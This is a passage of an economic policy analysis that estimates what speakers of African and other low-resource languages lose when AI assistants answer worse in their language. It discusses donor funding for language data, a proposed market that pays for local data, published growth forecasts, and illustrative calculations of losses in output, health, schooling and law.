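Several donors now pay for language data. Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* reports a commitment by the Gates Foundation and donors from Germany, Britain and Canada. Split equally among 50 languages, that would be $200,000 each. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) describes a call from another programme, LINGUA Africa, that advertised $250,000 for open data, models and applications. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that by August the programme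 had chosen 26 projects in health, farming, justice and other fields. The languages, dialects and sign languages they cover have more than 500 million speakers.

National and community projects pursue the same aim on a smaller scale. The University of Cape Town has publicly released a language model called MzansiLM. Olofsson cites GhanaNLP and Papa Reo, a Māori language project, as examples of communities that have a say in how others use their data, and thinks this control matters as much as the amount of data. People who can correct a dataset are also more likely to notice its errors.

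Donors are spending much more on AI services than on language data. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). The $10 million for African languages is 1% of that sum, although some of the $1 billion may also pay for data. The foundation had already agreed a $200 million partnership with Anthropic (Rinaldi, 2026, *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA*).

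allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) describes the best-known project, Horizon1000, a $50 million health initiative by the foundation and OpenAI. They announced it at the start of 2026, so there has been little time to find out whether it improves patients' health. The trials in Kenya are a reason to measure that directly, since better advice there had no clear effect on recovery.

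These programmes also have to be judged alongside changes in the care around them. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Bishop that savings from AI can't make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. If a clinic gains an AI assistant but loses its nurse, patients may get worse care even if they get better answers to their questions.

### Why companies collect too little local data

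Language data is nonrival, meaning many organisations can use the same recordings at once without using them up. This makes sharing valuable, but it weakens the incentive to pay for making the recordings.

Suppose a set of Kinyarwanda health recordings would cost $500,000 to make and be worth $200,000 to each of five organisations. The total benefit is $1 million, so the recordings are worth making. But an organisation that paid the full cost and shared the recordings would lose $300,000, while the other four would each gain $200,000 without paying. So all five may wait for somebody else to pay. If a richer organisation makes the recordings but keeps them to itself, the others must pay for their own or go without.

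The Center for Global Development notes that recordings of conversations about farming can also improve a model's ability to talk about health. An organisation that serves farmers has no commercial reason to count the gain to patients, and it cannot expect much revenue from the farmers either.

A shared fund could solve the payment problem, but its managers would have to be able to judge the quality of the recordings they bought. A manager in California who doesn't speak Kinyarwanda can count hours of speech, but can't tell whether the speakers sound natural or whether the transcript has the right medical terms. If buyers can't tell good recordings from bad, sellers have an incentive to supply whichever are cheaper to make. The fund would therefore need reviewers who know the language and the place and are independent of the seller.

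### A market for local data

The Center for Global Development proposes that governments, charities and AI companies create a fund to pay people who supply useful local data. The proposal is based on the advance market commitment, in which funders promise to buy a product before anyone has made it. A consortium used one to encourage companies to supply pneumococcal vaccines, which then reached millions of children. Contributors would share their data widely, and services that used it would report back on what users asked.

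Local people would review each other's contributions to the market. To make it harder for friends to approve each other's bad work, each contribution could go to several reviewers from culturally similar communities that are far apart. This is sensible, but it may be difficult for a language spoken in only one district. The market would also need privacy protections, because medical conversations are sensitive and voice recordings can identify people.

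The Center acknowledges that its design is incomplete, and the hardest unsolved problem is how much to pay. Funders can easily count vaccine doses and specify in advance what they must do, but the value of a recording depends on what other recordings already exist.

Suppose speech software misunderstands 40% of questions in a language. Training on either of two datasets, A or B, would cut that to 20%, but training on both would cut it only to 15%, because they overlap. The dataset added first seems to be worth 20 points, and the second only 5. A fund that pays for each dataset as if it came first would pay for 40 points of improvement when the actual total is 25, while one that pays for each as if it came last would pay for only 10.

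One possible rule is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each dataset's contribution over every order in which the datasets could have arrived. Here, each dataset would get credit for 12.5 points. But calculating the exact value means training a model on every possible combination of datasets, and the number of combinations grows from four with two datasets to more than a million with 20. Researchers can estimate the value from a sample of combinations, but even a few extra training runs would be expensive for a large model.

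The Center suggests basing payment on how many more people can use a service because of a contribution, but recognises that tracing one contribution through training is hard. AI companies would have to disclose which data they used, and contributors might wait years for their money. Payment by use could also repeat the bias of the ordinary market, because contributions in a language with many phone owners would earn more than those in a language whose speakers have no phones. The fund could correct this by paying more for each user in a poorly served group, but its managers would have to decide how much more.

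The fund could start with a simpler scheme, paying a fixed price for each hour of speech that local reviewers approve, up to a target such as the Hub's 500 hours. It could set aside some recordings to test whether software improves. The fund would sometimes overpay for data that added little. A single price would also attract the easiest recordings, so the fund should pay more for recordings of speakers whose speech current software most often gets wrong.

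## Estimates of the total loss

How much it is worth spending to close the answer gap depends on the size of the loss it causes. International organisations have forecast how AI will change income differences between countries, but their forecasts are based mainly on who can use AI and what work people do. Estimating the loss from worse answers also requires an assumption about answer quality, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

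### What the published forecasts assume

The most detailed forecast comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, take the productivity gain that AI might bring to a benchmark country and scale it for each region:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness) / (benchmark exposure × benchmark preparedness) × access

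Exposure is the share of workers in occupations whose required abilities overlap most with what AI can do. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access covers chips, data centres and data, and the main forecast sets it at 1 everywhere. A region with 80% of the benchmark's exposure and half its preparedness would therefore get 40% of its productivity gain. A model of the world economy, which allows for investment and trade, then converts productivity into output. The table gives the increase in output after ten years:

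| Region | High productivity growth (%) | Low productivity growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging economies, mainly Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Emerging economies, mainly Asia | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income group, including Nigeria and Bangladesh | 2.7 | 0.9 |
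| Rest of the world, including Kenya, Rwanda and Ethiopia | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The formula has no term for answer quality, so it gives a region the same gain whether its workers get good or bad answers. Another IMF scenario suggests how much quality might matter. When Cerutti and colleagues cut access to 0.5 in poorer countries other than China, which halves the productivity gain there, output ended up about one percentage point lower. If worse answers reduced the productivity gain by 20%, scaling that result proportionally would give a loss of about 0.4% of output, and about a third of that in the low-growth case. The IMF did not estimate these losses itself.

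The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) models three scenarios, in which AI raises annual productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points, by 1 point, or to the rate of the strongest decade on record. The World Bank calls these scenarios upper bounds. It mentions that poorer countries may have to adapt tools trained on English data, but each scenario applies the same productivity assumption to rich and poor countries, so it can't measure a gap between them.

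The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives quality more attention, though not in its headline figures. It argues that developing countries will benefit most from adapting AI to local conditions, and lists local-language data among the things AI needs to work well. According to the report's press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies and 18.7% in high-income ones. These shares don't measure how good AI's help would be in each language. The World Bank also expects a much smaller effect on productivity in developing economies "if current levels of AI exposure and adoption stay the same", but exposure and adoption don't measure quality either.

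*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses recorded output instead of a forecast. It covers 56 economies and 16 industries, and links the change in each industry's output between 2022 and 2023 to US data on exposure to AI and the IMF's AI preparedness index. It concludes that AI is likely to benefit advanced economies more in the short run. Countries with low preparedness often have low-resource languages, so some of the apparent effect of preparedness may come from worse AI answers in those languages. The method can't separate the two effects, and the data end only about a year after ChatGPT's release.

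The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report *The Next Great Divergence* also warns that unequal readiness for AI and uneven adoption could widen inequality between countries. According to SDG News, the report estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. That figure covers China as well as much poorer countries, so it doesn't measure what speakers of a particular language lose.

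### A range for lost output

A calculation that includes answer quality can be very simple. Poor language support may keep some people from using AI at all. Misra and colleagues, who compared countries with similar incomes and infrastructure, put the shortfall at 2.1 percentage points of working-age people. If each of them would have produced 1% more with AI, an assumed figure for occasional use, the loss is

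0.021 × 0.01 = 0.00021, or 0.021% of output

Other people use AI but get worse answers. Suppose that 60% of people come to use it routinely, that good answers would raise their output by 5%, and that worse answers remove a fifth of that gain. The loss is then

0.60 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6% of output

All three figures are assumptions, but they are plausible. According to UNDP, two in three people use AI in some high-income economies, compared with close to 5% in many low-income countries. The World Bank cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support agents in the Philippines 15% more productive. A worker who gained that much on a third of her work would produce 5% more overall. If the answers were good and 60% of people gained 5%, AI would raise output by 3%, which is close to the IMF's high-growth figure of 2.7% for its low-income group. If the IMF's low-growth figure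 of 0.9% is more accurate, losing a fifth of it would lower output by only 0.18%.

In a country of 50 million people that produces $50 billion a year, a loss of 0.021% is $10.5 million, or 21 cents a person. A loss of 0.6% is $300 million, or $6 a person. The 0.6% loss is measured against having English-quality answers, and the country would still be 2.4% richer than it would be without AI.

The loss grows as people use AI more, even if the answers get no worse. If 10% of people use AI now and gain 1% from it, a 20% quality discount lowers output by 0.02%. With heavy use the loss is 30 times as large, because six times as many people use AI and each has five times as much to gain from a good answer.

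The next table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The last two columns give the loss as a share of output.

| Assumption | Central value | Low to high | Loss at low value (%) | Loss at high value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-adoption** | | | | |
| People kept away (points) | 2.1 | 0.38 to 3.76 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| Gain per user (%) | 1 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.011 | 0.105 |
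| **Worse answers, heavy use** | | | | |
| People who use AI (%) | 60 | 16 to 73 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Gain per user (%) | 5 | 1 to 10 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Quality discount (%) | 20 | 3 to 40 | 0.09 | 1.20 |

The range of 0.38 to 3.76 points is Misra and colleagues' 95% confidence interval. The range for users runs from the Global South's current share to the United Arab Emirates' share. The ranges for the gain per user are assumptions.

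The quality discount is the hardest figure to choose because it differs from the gap in accuracy. In the fever example, each percentage point of lost accuracy removes 3–4% of the assistant's value to the family, since the family misses the benefit of a right answer and suffers from a wrong one. The best models' shortfall of less than one point on written exams in Swahili would imply a discount of about 3%. A ten-point shortfall would imply a discount of 31% for the remote family and 39% for the one near a clinic.

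The estimated loss ranges from about 0.005% of output, with all three heavy-use assumptions at their low values, to 2.9%, with all three at their high values. Neither extreme is likely, but they differ by a factor of about 600, so the central estimate of 0.6% deserves little confidence.

Adding the loss from non-adoption to the loss from heavy use would overstate the total, because people who don't use AI don't get worse answers from it. Suppose that 60% of people would use AI if it worked well in their language, but poor language support keeps 17% of them from using it, the proportion Misra and colleagues estimated for 2025. About 50% of people would then use AI, and they would gain 4% each instead of 5%. Output would be 2% higher than without AI instead of 3% higher, so the combined loss would be about 1%.

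The calculation also discounts the benefit of a worse assistant by less than 100%, so it assumes that people still gain something and can't account for losses. In the Kenyan business trial, however, owners of weaker firms with an AI adviser earned nearly 10% less than similar owners without one.

### What output leaves out

Output is a poor measure of some of the most serious harms. If a child dies because an assistant missed a danger sign, output hardly changes that year. A needless trip to a clinic raises output, because the family pays the bus fare and the clinic's fee.

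**Health.** Health economists often measure harm in healthy life-years, which count both years lost to early death and years lived in poor health, weighted by severity. The calculation is

healthy life-years lost = questions × follow rate × extra share of harmful answers × healthy life-years lost per harmful answer followed

In the test of small models that run locally, raters judged 25% of Hausa answers harmful after a second review, compared with 5% of English ones. If people asked such models a million questions in Hausa and acted on half of the answers, they would follow 100,000 more harmful answers than people who did the same in English. If one in a thousand of these additional answers led to a child losing 60 years of healthy life, the total loss would be 6,000 healthy life-years. If one in ten thousand did, it would be 600. The loss would be close to zero with the leading model in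 the same test, which gave no harmful answers in either language.

Using field trial results avoids having to guess the consequences of a harmful answer. The results of the Kenyan trial of AI Consult are compatible with up to 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If worse answers removed a fifth of that benefit, they would cause at most 2.6 extra failures per 1,000. This rough upper limit applies only to well-run clinics.

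A small fall in a farmer's yield can mean a larger percentage fall in her income. Suppose she sells her maize for $250 after spending $100 on seed and fertiliser. If bad advice reduces her harvest by 10%, she loses $25 of a $150 profit, or 17%. If she also follows advice to spend $20 more on fertiliser, her profit falls by 30% in total. The 0.6% fall in yields in the study of India's call centres would reduce this farmer's profit by 1%. If bad advice reduces harvests across a district, prices may rise, which would make up for some of the farmers' losses at the expense of people who buy food.

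**Schooling.** Worse tutoring may reduce earnings many years later. Suppose it lowers a pupil's test scores by 0.05 standard deviations, and each standard deviation is worth 10% of adult earnings. She then earns 0.5% less each year. If she would otherwise have earned $1,000 a year for 40 years, starting ten years from now, the loss is worth about $53 today at a 5% discount rate. If half the difference in learning fades before she starts work, the loss is about $26.

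**Law.** Suppose an employer owes a worker $600 in wages, and she has a 50% chance of winning her claim. If an AI assistant gives her the wrong deadline and she misses it, she loses $300 on average. Her employer gains the same amount, so national output may not change. A family that loses its land to a neighbour because of similar advice may also lose its harvest, its home and the collateral for a loan. Time in detention is best counted in days and reported separately, because any price on liberty would be arbitrary.

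The evidence covers the first part of each calculation better than the last part. A full estimate would need the figures missing from the table.

| | Measured difference | Loss per wrong answer followed |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Harmful answers 20 points more common in Hausa than in English, small local models | |
| Farming | Yields 0.6% lower where a language rule blocked more farmers' access to phone advice | |
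| Schooling | Scores 0.15 SD higher with a tutor that chose practice problems to suit each pupil | |
| Law | Models misstated the law 16 points more often for Sydney than for Los Angeles | |

Only the figure for Hausa compares answers in two languages. The others show how much advice or its quality can matter in each field, so multiplying them by the number of users would not give the total loss from the answer gap.

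Some of these losses also overlap with lost output. The 0.6% already includes a farmer's lower income and a former pupil's lower earnings, so adding them would count them twice. Lost years of healthy life, and money or land that passes from one person to another, are largely separate from lost output.

### Why a poor household's dollar counts for more

A loss of $25 does more harm to a household living on $500 a year than to one living on $50,000. Economists often model this by assuming that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so the same percentage change in income has the same effect on everyone's welfare.

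For the poorer household, losing $25 changes welfare by ln(475/500), or −0.051. For the richer one, the change is ln(49,975/50,000), or −0.0005, about a hundredth as much. The richer household would have to lose about $2,500 to suffer the same loss of welfare.

The distribution of losses within a country matters as much as their total. Suppose worse answers cost a country an average of $6 a person, and half of its people live on $500 a year and half on $1,500. If the whole loss falls on the richer half, they lose $12 each, or 0.8% of their income. If it falls on the poorer half, they lose 2.4% of theirs, and the welfare loss is three times as large, although output falls by the same amount. If AI spreads from richer early users to poorer people who get worse answers, the welfare loss could grow faster than the loss of output.

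Logarithmic welfare is an assumption. If the value of an extra dollar instead fell with the square of income, a loss to the poorer half would count nine times as much as the same loss to the richer half. Both rules also give extra weight to poor people's gains from AI, so neither by itself justifies withholding a service that is imperfect but useful.

### Could other obstacles matter more?

Many economists would argue that answer quality is a minor problem for people who lack electricity, credit, medicines or working courts. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack reliable internet. A study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, found that workers whose jobs AI could improve often lack reliable internet. The World Bank thinks electricity,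 education and a good business environment arguably matter even more than computing power and shared data.

Evidence from AI services supports the same conclusion. Many farmers couldn't find or afford what the advice required, and better decisions by Kenyan clinicians had no clear effect on patients' recovery.

Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about whole economies in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, their summary of an IMF workshop. They warn that even very large productivity gains in some tasks may add little to total output if energy supply, physical work or slow-moving organisations hold back the rest. They also note that Cerutti and colleagues' forecast doesn't explicitly include institutional and organisational frictions, so it may overstate what AI will add. If so, the loss from worse answers would also be smaller.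 But Barhoumi and colleagues say that organisations delay using AI partly because they doubt that models are reliable, so better answers could remove some of the friction.

Weak institutions can reduce a country's output by far more than 0.6%, the central estimate of the loss from worse AI answers. Olimov, Tsai and Yang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Bribery, Technology Choice, and Capital Accumulation*, calibrated a model of bribery that does not involve AI, using surveys of about 37,000 firms in 148 countries. In the model, ending bribery raises output by 5.8% and household consumption by 3.0% in the poorest third of countries.

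How far this weakens the case for better answers depends on how the obstacles interact. Suppose a health worker gives 70% of sick children the right prescription, better advice would raise that to 90%, and the clinic has the drug in stock half the time:

| | Drug in stock half the time | Drug always in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Children treated correctly with current advice (%) | 35 | 70 |
| Children treated correctly with better advice (%) | 45 | 90 |

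Restocking the clinic helps 35 more children in every 100, while better advice helps only 10 more, so the sceptics are right that the drug shortage is the bigger problem here. Better advice on prescriptions would help nobody if the clinic never had the drug, but once the shortage ends, it helps 20 more children instead of 10. Progress on roads, credit and medicines therefore makes the quality of advice more important.

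The IMF's formula suggests that quality could matter as much as a large improvement in preparedness. One of Cerutti and colleagues' scenarios raises the preparedness index in low-income countries from 0.38 to 0.48, the level of the best-prepared country in that group. This increases their productivity gain from AI by 26%. Removing a 20% quality discount would increase the gain by 25%. If the true discount is 3%, removing it would increase the gain by only about 3%, much less than the improvement in preparedness would.

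The size of an obstacle is also a poor guide to what a government should tackle first, because some obstacles cost much less to remove than others. A road serves only the places along it, while a developer who improves an AI model's answers in Kinyarwanda does so for everyone who uses the model in that language. In the country that loses $300 million a year, a $200,000 project to collect language data would pay for itself if it removed 1/1,500 of one year's loss. Moscona and Sastry estimate that technology suited to other places explains 15–20% of the differences in farm productivity, which is a reason not to assume that poor local fit is always a minor problem.

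### The measurements that would help most

At today's levels of use, more precise figures on how many people are kept from using AI by language barriers would hardly change the estimate. Even the top of Misra and colleagues' interval implies a loss of only 0.038% of output. The quality discount matters far more, because the loss ranges from 0.09% to 1.20% across the plausible values in the table. Trials that compare two versions of the same assistant would measure the discount directly. If they put it between 10% and 20%, the range for the loss would narrow to between 0.3% and 0.6%.

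The gain per user is almost as uncertain. Trials would have to measure farmers' profits, shopkeepers' earnings and workers' output over a year or more, because faster work on a single task may not raise a person's income. They should also report the average effect on everyone offered the assistant, including people who ignore its advice.

For health, the most useful figures would be how often assistants miss dangers in each language, how often people follow those answers, and what happens to the patients. Researchers rarely measure what happens to patients. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on the use of AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Tests of assistants should also use the models people actually have access to.

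Researchers would need to collect these figures from the same people. Suppose half of users could gain 2% from good answers but lose a tenth of that gain to poor quality, while the other half could gain 8% but lose three tenths. Multiplying the average gain of 5% by the average share lost, 20%, gives a loss of 1% of output per user. The actual average loss is 1.3%, because the users with the most to gain also get the worst answers. If 60% of people used AI, the total loss would be 0.78% of output instead of 0.6%.
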